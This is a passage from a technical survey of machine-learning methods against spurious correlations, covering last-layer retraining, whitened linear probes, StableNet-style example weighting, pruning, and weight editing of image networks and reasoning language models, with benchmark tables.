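| Last layer, data as they come | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Last layer, equal classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer, selected examples (SELF) | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Last layer, equal groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

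Balancing the classes worked as well as balancing the groups on Waterbirds and nearly as well on CivilComments. However, the Waterbirds result is weak evidence that group labels are unnecessary, because balancing the classes in that dataset's evenly split validation set also balances the groups. On CelebA, where class balancing does not balance the groups, it scored 13 points lower than DFR.

LaBonte and colleagues varied the number of worst-group examples in the refitting data and found that the first quarter of them produced, on average, 67% of the gain over ERM.

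SELF (selective last-layer fine-tuning) looks for such examples without group labels. Its best version compares the final network with a copy saved earlier in training and selects the held-out examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. Only those examples, as few as 20, need class labels. Training then continues on the last layer from its existing weights.

On CivilComments, selecting examples by disagreement gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 62.7% for selecting the examples that the final network got most wrong. Worst-group accuracy on this dataset falls during training, which contradicts the assumption behind Just Train Twice that the early network is more biased. But random selection also did well, with 80.2% on CelebA and 80.5% on CivilComments, although the CelebA result varied widely between runs. SELF still used group labels to choose its settings,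 though it remained robust with 1% of them.

Without using group labels, LaBonte and colleagues trained a network on 95% of the data with balanced classes, then refitted its last layer on the other 5%, also with balanced classes. Compared with training on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points on three data sets but lowered it on MultiNLI. They called the gain a "free lunch" and could not explain it, since the 5% had the same group imbalance as the 95%.

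### The search for an explanation

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) at first suspected that neural collapse explained why the method works. In neural collapse, the features of all training examples in a class converge on the class average late in training. Large groups dominate that average, so a last layer trained on collapsed features could fit the small groups poorly. The features of held-out examples do not collapse this way, so gradient descent on them should approach the max-margin solution, which under some conditions is also best for the worst group.

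Both halves of this hypothesis failed. To measure collapse, Hill and colleagues used

NC = trace(S_within × S_between⁺) / number of classes

where S_within describes how features spread around their class averages, S_between describes how the class averages spread around their common mean, and ⁺ marks a form of matrix inverse. Under complete collapse, NC falls to zero. Computing it exactly for a ResNet-50 would take 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated it with random vectors. NC did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and its values on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

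The margins did not explain the gains either. After ten times the usual number of steps, the new last layer was still far from the max-margin solution. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 for the Waterbirds groups, 0.5 for CelebA and zero for CivilComments.

Hill and colleagues then varied the balance of groups. They set the minority groups at 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the first stage and the last layer, and kept the total amount of data fixed. Refitting the last layer gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the first-stage data, and accuracy fell when its data were less balanced. The refitted network's worst-group accuracy closely followed that of an ERM network trained on data with the same balance, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds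 and CivilComments.

On this account, much of the free lunch came from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues sampled the smaller class more often in the first stage, which causes the late collapse in worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting the last layer with balanced classes restores that accuracy, because a linear layer on fixed features does not collapse in the same way. On Waterbirds, the results with half of the validation set are strong because its backgrounds are balanced. That does not explain the results LaBonte and colleagues got by splitting the Waterbirds training set alone. A few combinations in the newer experiments also beat every ERM network by more than one standard deviation, so the choice of examples may matter beyond their balance.

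The same explanation covers automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a 2023 method that needs no group labels to fit the last layer. It gives each held-out example the example weight

w_i ∝ exp(−γ × p_i) / (number of held-out examples in its class)

where p_i is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.95. Bias-conflicting examples tend to have low p, so AFR roughly balances the groups. With γ = 0, it only balances the classes.

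### How large the example weights should be

Weighting examples instead of discarding data keeps every held-out example, but the weights have to be the right size. The ratio of class sizes works best when there is plenty of data per feature. If there is so little data per feature that the classifier can fit every example, the weights have no lasting effect. Stromberg and colleagues worked out what happens between these two extremes.

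They modelled the features of two classes as round Gaussian clouds with equal spread, centred on opposite sides of the origin. Let δ be the number of features divided by the number of examples, and π the share of the smaller class. With squared loss, the two classes have equal error when each example in the smaller class has the example weight

r = (1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

and the others have an example weight of 1. The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. The second is a correction that vanishes when examples are plentiful. It is needed because a heavily weighted example partly pulls the classifier towards its own noise, which does nothing for new examples of its class. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, r is 7 instead of 4. As δ approaches 2π, r grows without limit, and beyond that point no example weight equalises the errors.

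The table gives the error on the worse class, calculated from their equations with π = 0.2 and class centres two standard deviations from the midpoint.

| Method | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal example weights | 9.4% | 11.3% |
| Discarding examples until classes are equal | 9.1% | 17.9% |
| Ratio of class sizes (r = 4) | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| Corrected value (r = 7 or 13) | 5.5% | 8.4% |

Discarding does badly because it leaves fewer examples per feature. The correction helps little in the first column and hurts in the second, where the plain ratio gives lower errors on both classes. Stromberg and colleagues' proof that the corrected value minimises the larger error relies on the assumption that raising r always lowers the smaller class's error. That assumption held in their simulations but fails here at δ = 0.3.

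Most of a network's features carry little information, so to apply the rule to images, Stromberg and colleagues counted only the directions needed to capture 99% of the variance. There were three for hair texture in CelebA and two for aeroplanes and trucks. With 20 examples, of which 9% are aeroplanes, the rule gives aeroplanes a weight of about 21, compared with 10 under the plain ratio. In samples this small, the corrected weights balanced the two classes better than the plain ratio, even with only one or two aeroplanes. With 1,000 CelebA images, the two rules give almost the same weight, and neither was optimal. The experiments balanced classes, and the researchers leave spurious correlations to a richer model.

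### Features that mix the lesion and the patch

Retraining the last layer can change a feature's weight but cannot separate core from spurious information within that feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for features that combine the two, using photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half of the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, have a coloured patch stuck to the skin. They pasted patches onto some malignant images to complete the four groups for refitting and testing.

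| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 21 points on the group where ERM did worst. But benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group, so the lowest accuracy across groups rose by only 13 points. After refitting, the network was much more accurate on images with a patch than on images without one, for both diagnoses. One possible reason is that the pasted patches look different from real ones, which would make them a new clue to malignancy.

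DFR set 96% of the last layer's network weights to zero on this task, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the features it dropped responded mainly to patches or image edges. Of the features it kept, some responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. No choice of last layer can keep such a feature's response to the lesion without also keeping its response to the patch. The evidence for these mixed features comes from maps of where each feature is active in example images, which Le and colleagues caution may be inaccurate.

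In other cases, such as the cars and trucks with a perfect shortcut or Waterbirds without ImageNet training, the core information is largely missing. All these tests involve a single shortcut. The last layer's task is harder when images contain several, such as a watermark and a misleading background.

### Whitening the features

Even when the core feature is present, a last layer may rely more on the shortcut because of the shortcut's scale. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace this to the penalty on large network weights. A linear probe, such as a refitted last layer, is a linear classifier fitted on a network's frozen features.

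Describe the features by uncorrelated directions, and let λ_k be the variance along direction k. Let c_k be the influence of that direction on the output, meaning how much the output changes when an example moves by one standard deviation along it. The squared size of the last layer's network weights is then

Σ a_k² = Σ c_k² / λ_k

Both L2 regularisation and the max-margin solution keep this sum small. If the background varies along a direction with variance 25 and the bird along one with variance 1, giving the background the same influence as the bird adds only 1/25 as much to the sum. The classifier will therefore tend to use the background even if the bird separates the training images just as well.

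Whitening divides each uncorrelated direction by its standard deviation before the fit. Every λ_k becomes 1 and the penalty becomes Σ c_k², so it is no longer smaller for high-variance directions. Rescaling each feature separately, as DFR does, is not enough, because if 100 rescaled features all rise and fall with the background, their shared direction still has a variance of 100.

When there are nearly as many features as examples, some directions have almost no measured variance, and dividing by that variance would amplify noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore used a standard method that adjusts the estimated variances.

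They also proved a limit for a simplified model with one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise features than training examples. After whitening, the influence of the spurious feature no longer depends on its scale. In their simulated setting, the spurious feature is right 90% of the time and is five times as large as the core feature, and the formula gives the core feature about 46 times as much influence.

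On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a class-balanced linear probe by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over rescaling each feature. It also helped significantly on CelebA. The Waterbirds gain is stronger evidence of transfer than most results on this data set because neither the fit nor the choice of settings relied on group labels or balanced backgrounds. Holstege and colleagues chose the penalty by class-balanced accuracy on a validation set as skewed as the training data, with only 13 waterbirds on land.

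Whitening also improved DFR and AFR on Waterbirds. It did not significantly change either method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA or MultiNLI, where their classifiers already relied less on high-variance directions.

For the plain probe on MultiNLI, whitening moved the classifier away from high-variance directions but did not significantly change worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a model may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Whitening also relies on the shortcut having high variance. If the core feature has high variance instead, whitening could remove a useful preference for it.

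## Weighting examples to make features independent: StableNet

Stable learning weights examples to make features statistically independent, whereas whitening transforms the features to remove correlations between them. If dogs and water no longer tend to occur together in the weighted data, water stops being a useful sign of a dog. Stable learning needs no group labels or knowledge of the target distribution.

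### Two features in a table

Suppose that 45% of a set of photographs show a dog in water and 45% show another animal on land. The remaining 10% are split evenly between dogs on land and other animals in water. Write a for the animal and b for the background. Half the photographs show a dog and half show water, so if the two were independent, each combination would make up 25% of the set. The example weight that produces this is

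w(a, b) = p(a) × p(b) / p(a, b)

| Combination | Share of photographs | Example weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in water | 45% | 0.56 | 25% |
| Dog on land | 5% | 5 | 25% |
| Other animal in water | 5% | 5 | 25% |
| Other animal on land | 45% | 0.56 | 25% |

Before weighting, 90% of the photographs with water show a dog. After weighting, 50% do, the same share as among photographs without water. However, weighting reduces the effective sample size to 36% of the number of photographs.

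Correlation can also hide a relevant feature. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, give an example with two features that are both present in 40% of cases and both absent in 40%, while each is present alone in 10%. The first feature raises the outcome by 5 and the second lowers it by 3. Because the two usually occur together, the average outcome is 1 whether or not the second feature is present. With decorrelating weights, the average is −0.5 when the second feature is present and 2.5 when it is absent, which recovers its true effect of −3.

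An ordinary regression on both features would get these two cases right without weights. Weights matter when the model is too simple to fit the true relation. Suppose a feature scores how doglike an animal looks as 0, 1 or 2, with a third of the animals at each score, and only those with a score of 2 are dogs. Water appears behind 90% of the dogs and 10% of the other animals. A straight line in the score cannot reproduce the jump between scores 1 and 2, so including water reduces the error. Least squares therefore gives water a coefficient of 0.35, almost as large as the score's 0.36. With decorrelating weights, the coefficients are 0 for water and 0.5 for the score.

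### From tables to networks

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to image networks in a method called StableNet. The features are the numbers that the network passes to its final classifier. They are not labeled as describing the dog or the water, so StableNet aims to make every pair of features independent. The 512 features of a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, form 130,816 pairs.

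Removing ordinary correlations is not enough, because covariance measures only linear dependence. If A is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and B = A², their covariance is zero even though A determines B. StableNet therefore passes each feature through several random cosine waves, called random Fourier features:

h(x) = √2 × cos(ωx + φ)

Here ω comes from a standard normal distribution and φ is a random angle between 0 and 2π. With five waves per feature, each pair of features has 25 covariances between waves. The sum of their squares measures how dependent the two features are, and StableNet looks for

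the example weights w that minimise the total of this sum over all pairs of features

The weights cannot be negative and must average 1.

The formula printed in the paper multiplies both waves by the example weight before taking their covariance, so each product contains the square of the weight and the result does not quite measure independence. Applied directly to the dog and water table, with feature values coded as −1 and 1, the formula reaches zero when the rare combinations have three times the weight of the common ones. Independence requires nine times the weight, which is where a standard weighted covariance reaches zero.

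Training on small batches creates another difficulty, because a few dozen images say little about correlations in the whole data set. StableNet keeps several blocks of stored features and example weights, each the size of one batch. For every new batch, it then takes these steps:

1. Compute the features of the new images and append the stored features to them.
2. Adjust the new images' example weights to reduce the dependence between features, keeping the stored weights fixed.
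3. Update the network on the weighted loss.
4. Replace each stored block with α × (old block) + (1 − α) × (new batch).

A block with α near 1 changes slowly and retains more from older batches, while a smaller α favours recent batches. The memory required depends on the number of blocks, not the size of the data set. However, each stored row is an average over unrelated images, so the blocks only approximate the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, results varied noticeably when they stored no features, and storing more features made the results more stable and slightly more accurate.

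### Results on unseen domains

Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on images from domains (styles or sources) that were missing from training. PACS contains seven kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines photographs of five kinds of object from four collections. In the PACS and VLCS tests shown here, the networks trained on three domains and were tested on the fourth. NICO has photographs of each category in ten contexts, such as on grass or running, and the researchers used eight for training and two for testing.

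They also used MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits over patches of photographs. In its harder versions, each digit has a dominant background in training, and that background is paired with a different digit in testing.

The table gives average test accuracy. A dominant domain has five times as many training images as each of the others.

| Test | ERM | StableNet |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, domains of similar size | 79.9% | 84.7% |
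| PACS, one dominant domain | 72.9% | 79.7% |
| VLCS, domains of similar size | 72.5% | 77.7% |
| VLCS, one dominant domain | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| NICO, one dominant context | 51.7% | 59.8% |
| MNIST-M, random backgrounds | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| MNIST-M, dominant background in 95% of images | 66.1% | 75.5% |

The gains were largest where the training data were most lopsided, as expected if the weights were removing misleading correlations. On NICO, removing non-linear dependence as well as linear correlations worked better than removing linear correlations alone. These tests come closer to measuring transfer than the balanced Waterbirds test set does, because the test domains were not used in training.

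The ERM baseline may have been weak, though. Zhang and colleagues trained every method on PACS and VLCS for 30 epochs with the same learning rate, and did not tune ERM separately. A year earlier, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had compared nine algorithms on seven multi-domain data sets and found that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art across all seven.

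StableNet did not yet exist, so their comparison does not test it directly. But Idrissi and colleagues' results for ERM on Waterbirds showed that careful tuning can improve performance by more than any gain in the table.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method for unseen domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing among trained models. StableNet makes that choice harder because it adds settings for the number of waves, the number of stored blocks and how quickly each block changes.

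### Why independence should help

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, asked which features a model should use when the distribution of inputs may change in unknown ways. Their answer is the minimal stable variable set, the smallest set of features S for which

E[Y | S] = E[Y | all features]

Here E[Y | S] is the expected label given the features in S. Given these features, the other features do not change the expected label. In the example with the doglike score, S contains the score but not the water.

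The proof that weighting finds this set is short. Suppose the example weights make all the features independent, with an average of zero. Weighted least squares then gives feature X_i the coefficient

β_i = (weighted average of X_i × Y) / (weighted average of X_i²)

If X_i is outside S, the expected label depends only on features that are independent of X_i under the weights. The numerator is therefore the average of X_i times the average of Y, which is zero. This holds even if the true relation between features and label is nonlinear. The guarantee for features inside S is weaker, because it is only that some suitable weights give each of them a nonzero coefficient.

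The result assumes unlimited data and perfect weights. It also assumes that the probability of each label given the features stays the same (covariate shift) and that every combination of feature values has some chance of appearing in training. With limited data, the bound on the error in the coefficients has two main parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of examples but grows with the largest example weight. The other comes from errors in the weights, and more examples reduce it only if they make the weights more accurate.

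Xu and colleagues also ran simulations with ten features, five of them relevant, and 10,000 examples. Weighting the examples to decorrelate the features generally identified the relevant ones better than eight standard selection methods did. But a version that removed only linear correlations failed when the spurious correlation was strong and the label depended on the features in a complicated way.

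### Where the theory does not reach

The assumption of covariate shift excludes some of the most important shortcuts. In Lin and colleagues' digit example, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, but only shape's relation to the label is stable. Weighting the examples to make shape and colour independent lowers these figures to about 65% and 80%. Colour is still the better predictor, because weights that depend only on the features cannot change how often each label occurs with a given shape and colour. Decorrelation therefore does not remove the shortcut if colour's relation to the label changes when the model is used.

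The proof also covers linear regression on a fixed list of variables, whereas a network's features change during training. A single feature can respond to both the dog and the water, as Le and colleagues found for skin lesions and patches, and no example weights can separate the two within that feature. A network may also represent one property with many nearly identical features, and making these independent would require combinations of feature values that almost never occur. The minimal stable variable set is defined through an expected label, which suits regression and two-class problems, but all four of StableNet's benchmarks have more than two classes.

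It is also unclear why a large network would need the weights. In *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022) point out that their simulations need some mismatch between the model and the true relation, because otherwise ordinary training would find the stable features by itself. They created the mismatch by fitting models too simple for the data, but a deep network is rarely too simple. If it fits all its training images, the weights may also lose their effect if training continues long enough, although 30 epochs may be too few for that to happen.

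### The cost of removing every correlation

Decorrelating many features at once can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If ten features form five separate pairs, each as strongly related as dogs and water in the table, the effective sample size would be 0.36⁵, or 0.6%, of the actual size. For a set of 10,000 images, that is about 60.

Much of this loss may be unnecessary. A dog's ears and muzzle occur together because both are parts of the dog, and relying on both does not hurt a model. Yu and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on StableNet, simulated data in which the relevant features had correlations of 0.9 with each other. They trained each method on data with one spurious correlation and tested it on data where that correlation varied in strength and sometimes reversed. The table gives the average prediction error, so lower is better.

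| Method | 1,000 training examples | 2,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.435 | 0.428 |
| Weights that remove all linear correlations | 0.586 | 0.421 |
| Sparse variable independence (SVI) | 0.356 | 0.357 |

With 1,000 examples, removing all the correlations was worse than using no weights. In small samples, the effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the actual number.

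Yu and colleagues' method, SVI, alternates between learning example weights and selecting features. The selection step gives each feature i a probability μ_i of being stable. The next round of weighting multiplies the covariance of features i and j by 1 − μ_i × μ_j, then squares the result. Two features that both look stable can therefore remain correlated, and the weighting mainly reduces correlation between stable features and unstable ones.

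They also tested SVI on real tabular data. To predict house prices, they trained on houses from one construction period and tested on five others, and SVI beat the existing methods on four of the five. To predict income, they trained on white women and tested on nine other groups defined by race and sex. The methods differed little on the four groups of women. On the five groups of men, every method lost accuracy, but SVI lost the least.

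Fröhlich and colleagues reduce this drawback by decorrelating one feature at a time from all the others. They also set a minimum effective sample size, such as 25% of the examples. If the effective sample size falls below this minimum, the method caps the largest weights and spreads the excess over the rest. They mainly aim to measure which features matter, but they also tested predictions on simulated data in which the features were independent.

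Random forests, which combine many decision trees, often improved. In one case, two relevant features were both strongly correlated with the same irrelevant feature. With 5,000 training examples, the share of the outcome's variance that the forest explained rose from 44.5% to 66.8% on test data with independent features and stayed almost the same on ordinary test data.

Neural networks gained much less. In three simulations with 1,000 features, the share of variance explained on independent features fell from 40.9% to 39.9% in the first, fell from 10.6% to 6.8% in the second, and rose from 12.8% to 13.8% in the third. Fröhlich and colleagues did not tune the networks, which may partly explain this. Still, the irrelevant features were known columns of a table, which should be easier to handle than the features of an image network.

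### Recent uses

*Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (Ying, Gong and colleagues, 2025) applies StableNet's objective in a method for tables. The method searches for useful combinations of columns, such as the sum of two measurements. Each training example is a set of candidate columns together with the accuracy a model reached using it, so the weights apply to these sets rather than to the table's rows. Removing the weights lowered the scores on all six data sets in the ablation. This supports using decorrelation to guide a search for features, but it is only indirect evidence about weighting ordinary data.

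*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses independence more narrowly. It works with networks that first score an image on concepts people can interpret, such as "beach", and then predict the label from those scores. An expert marks the concepts that should not matter, and the method uses permutation weighting to make them independent of the label. It leaves correlations among the other concepts alone.

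Permutation weighting starts from the list of marked concept scores v and labels y in the training data. A second list has the same scores but shuffled labels, which breaks any link between the two. A classifier then learns to estimate the probability η that a given pair came from the shuffled list, and the example weight is

w = η / (1 − η)

When the lists are equally long and the classifier is ideal, this equals p(v) × p(y) / p(v, y), the same ratio as in the dog and water table. If a combination makes up 5% of the original list and 25% of the shuffled one, η is 25/30 and the weight is 5. The method also works with continuous scores, so it doesn't require sorting the images into groups.

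The weights still become unstable when some combinations are very rare, so Enouen and Galhotra also alter some of the common images, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. Together, the expert's choices, the weights and the altered images improved worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model.

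## Changing the network's own weights: pruning and editing

A trained network's reliance on a shortcut must come from its weights, so another approach is to find the weights responsible and change them. Pruning sets many weights to zero, while editing gives selected weights new values. Both work best when the network uses different weights for the shortcut and the core feature.

### Removing connections with a mask

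Each weight in a network is the strength of a connection between two units, so setting it to zero removes the connection. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* that a network will use a predictive spurious feature whenever some path through its connections can carry it. They therefore try to cut those paths, which could be anywhere in the network.

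Biased training data make it hard to tell which connections to cut. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier whose labels and features are all −1 or 1. One core feature always equals the label, and each of several spurious features agrees with it with probability p. Pruning keeps the core connection with probability π_0 and the connection for spurious feature i with probability π_i. The training error is then at most

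2 × exp(−2 × (π_0 + (2p − 1) × Σ α_i × π_i)² / (1 + 4 × Σ α_i²))

where α_i is the network weight on spurious feature i divided by the weight on the core feature. Keeping spurious connections makes the sum in the numerator larger and so lowers the bound. In a test set where the spurious features are right half the time, 2p − 1 is zero and these connections bring no benefit. A mask chosen to lower the training error will therefore tend to keep them. Giving bias-conflicting examples enough extra weight makes the training bound equal to the test bound.

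In this example, very long training would also make the spurious features unimportant, because their network weights settle at a fixed value while the core weight keeps growing. But the core weight grows only logarithmically with training time, so the spurious features still matter after any realistic amount of training.

Debiased contrastive weight pruning has four steps:

1. Train a deliberately biased network with the loss from Learning from Failure, and treat the training examples it misclassifies as bias-conflicting.
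2. Train the main network by ERM and freeze its weights.
3. Give every connection a number Θ, which sets its probability of surviving to 1/(1 + e^(−Θ)). At each step, draw a random mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities, run the masked network and adjust the numbers to lower the loss.
4. Keep the connections whose probability is above one half, remove the rest and fine-tune the surviving network weights.

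Steps 3 and 4 both use the loss

λ × (average loss on suspected bias-conflicting examples) + (average loss on the others) + (alignment term)

The alignment term pulls the features of suspected bias-conflicting examples towards those of other examples in the same class. On Waterbirds, it would bring the features of waterbirds on land closer to those of waterbirds on water. Step 3 also penalises large values of Θ, which pulls each survival probability towards the threshold of one half unless the loss pushes it away.

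Park and colleagues expect step 3 to cause less of the memorisation that Sagawa and colleagues found in large networks, because the mask changes at every step and the penalty favours removing connections.

They tested the method on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Biased FFHQ, with 0.5% of the training examples bias-conflicting. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each type of object usually appears with its own type of image damage, such as blur or frost. In Biased FFHQ, the task is to judge whether a face is young or old, and gender is the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on balanced test images for the first two datasets and on bias-conflicting test images for the third.

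| Method | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Biased FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.4% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| Mask trained with the ordinary loss | 61.0% | 23.9% | 54.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 83.7% | 27.0% | 56.5% |
| Debiased contrastive weight pruning | 93.4% | 35.9% | 60.4% |

The second row is consistent with the theory, since a mask trained on the unmodified biased data did little better than no mask. On CelebA, debiased pruning raised worst-group accuracy from 47.0% to 79.3%, slightly above the 76.8% of Just Train Twice.

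Much of this gain comes from example weights. In a separate test on Colored MNIST, ERM scored 43.1%. Without pruning, oversampling the suspected bias-conflicting images raised accuracy to 73.2%, and adding the alignment term raised it to 79.3%. Pruning added another 8.7 points to reach 88.0%. Pruning mattered more on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 67.9% without it.

The method tolerates errors in its first step, which flags bias-conflicting images. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting images, 86% of the images it flagged were bias-conflicting. When Park and colleagues flagged images with an early-stopped ERM network instead, only 20% were. Accuracy fell from 41.6% to 36.2% but stayed above ERM's 28.0%.

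The masks removed about 90% of the connections. A standard pruning method that removed as many without regard to bias did not help, scoring 44.2% on a milder version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 45.7% for the full network. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) described BISE, which also extracts smaller networks from ordinarily trained ones. These did better than the full networks on unbiased test images. In both papers, the test images come from the same benchmarks as the training images, so the results do not show that the gains transfer beyond those benchmarks.

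### Editing a single network weight

In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) change only one last-layer weight per class. They wanted a method that works on an already trained model, because people often discover a shortcut only after deploying the model.

They adapt a technique for making a classifier forget a class. A spurious feature is not a class, but they treat it as a fictitious sub-class within the real ones. On Waterbirds, for example, "water background" becomes a sub-class to forget. The method works as follows:

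1. Copy the trained network, give the copy a new last layer and train only that layer to predict the spurious feature, such as water or land.
2. Score every connection in the copy's last layer by how strongly and exclusively it serves the sub-class.
3. Change the corresponding network weight in the original.

The score of a connection for sub-class c is

score = (H_gradient / H_activation) × A_c × G_c

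Here A_c is the connection's total activation on examples of c, and G_c is the total size of the loss gradient for its weight on those examples. The two H terms are entropies, which measure how evenly the gradients and activations are spread over the classes. A connection scores high when it is active mainly for c and its weight affects the loss on many classes.

The edit replaces the chosen network weight w with

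new w = −(S + 1) / w

where S is the sum of the squares of the other network weights leading to the same output. This value makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. If the three network weights leading to an output are 0.5, 1 and 1, editing the first changes it from 0.5 to −6.

Such a large change could damage the model, so Hakemi and colleagues apply only part of it:

new w = r × (−(S + 1) / w) + (1 − r) × w

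The neutralisation rate r runs from 0 to 1. In the example, an r of 10% changes the network weight from 0.5 to −0.15. The weight reaches zero at an r of about 7.7%, so even a modest r can turn a positive weight negative. This may explain how a single edit can counter a shortcut that many features carry. If those features rise and fall together, a negative weight on one of them can cancel positive weights on the others.

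Hakemi and colleagues set r by binary search. They treat a value as too high if average accuracy falls sharply compared with the worst group's gain, or if another group becomes the worst. This rule requires knowing each group's accuracy, although they describe the method as free of group labels. Training the copy also requires examples labelled with the spurious feature, but these need not come from the original training set.

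The table gives worst-group accuracy. In MetaShift, the training images show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while all the test images show the animals with shelves.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.3% | 48.8% | 62.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| One edited weight per class | 93.2% | 84.9% | 78.3% |

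The edit matched the best methods on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. The best r was 13% on Waterbirds and 65% on CelebA. Hakemi and colleagues attribute the difference to CelebA features mixing gender with hair colour more than Waterbirds features mix background with bird. The CelebA copy also learned gender from 202,599 images, more than the 162,770 in the training set, so the images used to find the connection probably included test images.

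MetaShift comes closest to a test of transfer, because no training image shows a shelf. A small edit raised accuracy on both cats and dogs. But the right r was far smaller on MetaShift than on the other two sets, and when r was too high, the worst group changed from dogs to cats. Someone who did not know the new background would have to choose r without seeing how it affected each group there.

A network can fail to forget a sub-class that has no connection of its own. Hakemi and colleagues took a network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even and tried to make it forget one digit at a time. This worked for every digit except 3, probably because a 3 shares nearly all its features with an 8.

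### Editing a language model with 20 pairs of problems

Language models that reason step by step can also respond to irrelevant features. Many models become less accurate when a problem includes irrelevant details, such as the year a shop opened in a question about the price of its pencils. In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to correct this by editing the network's weights without further training.

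They first add an irrelevant condition to maths problems and keep the pairs in which the model solves the original but fails on the altered version. They use 20 pairs for each model, all from the Math500 collection.

The next step compares the model's internal activations on the two versions. A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer adds to these numbers. SWEET extracts two directions from them.

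The token-level direction captures the immediate effect of the irrelevant condition. To compute it, Fu and colleagues give the model the same written reasoning after each version of the problem, find the positions where its predictions of the next token (a word or part of one) differ most, and average the differences in activation at those positions. The sequence-level direction captures broader changes. The model writes its own answer to each version, and Fu and colleagues subtract the average activation over one answer from the average over the other.

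SWEET reduces the influence of numbers that vary greatly from pair to pair, then scales each direction to length one. Next, it looks for neurons and attention heads that push the model's activations along these directions. Neurons process one position at a time, while attention heads bring in information from other positions. If a neuron or head adds the vector c to the activations, its contribution along direction d is the dot product d · c. SWEET averages this contribution over the 20 pairs and ranks the neurons and heads with positive averages.

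The edit removes direction d from the output weights W of each selected part:

new W = W − d × (d · W)

Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8) and a neuron's output weights are (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so the edit subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The neuron's output now has no component along d, whatever its input, and its component at right angles to d is unchanged.

Fu and colleagues removed the token-level direction from the top quarter of the positively scored neurons and the sequence-level direction from all positively scored heads. They chose these proportions on 100 Math500 problems and their altered versions, so the method used more data than the 20 pairs. The table gives accuracy averaged over five collections of maths problems.

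| Model | Original problems, before | Original problems, after | Altered problems, before | Altered problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 34.5% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.1% | 68.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 46.1% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.4% | 78.1% | 66.4% | 75.7% |
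| Qwen3-4B | 76.7% | 74.0% | 65.6% | 73.0% |
| Average | 65.2% | 67.2% | 53.7% | 65.5% |

On average, accuracy on the altered problems rose by 11.8 points. The relative gap, which is the difference between the two accuracies divided by accuracy on the original problems, fell from 17.6% to 2.5%.

After the edit, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, fell from 54.4% to 40.0% on the originals and from 43.3% to 41.1% on the altered versions. The gap between the two nearly disappeared because the model had become worse at the original problems. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because there were only 90 AIME problems.

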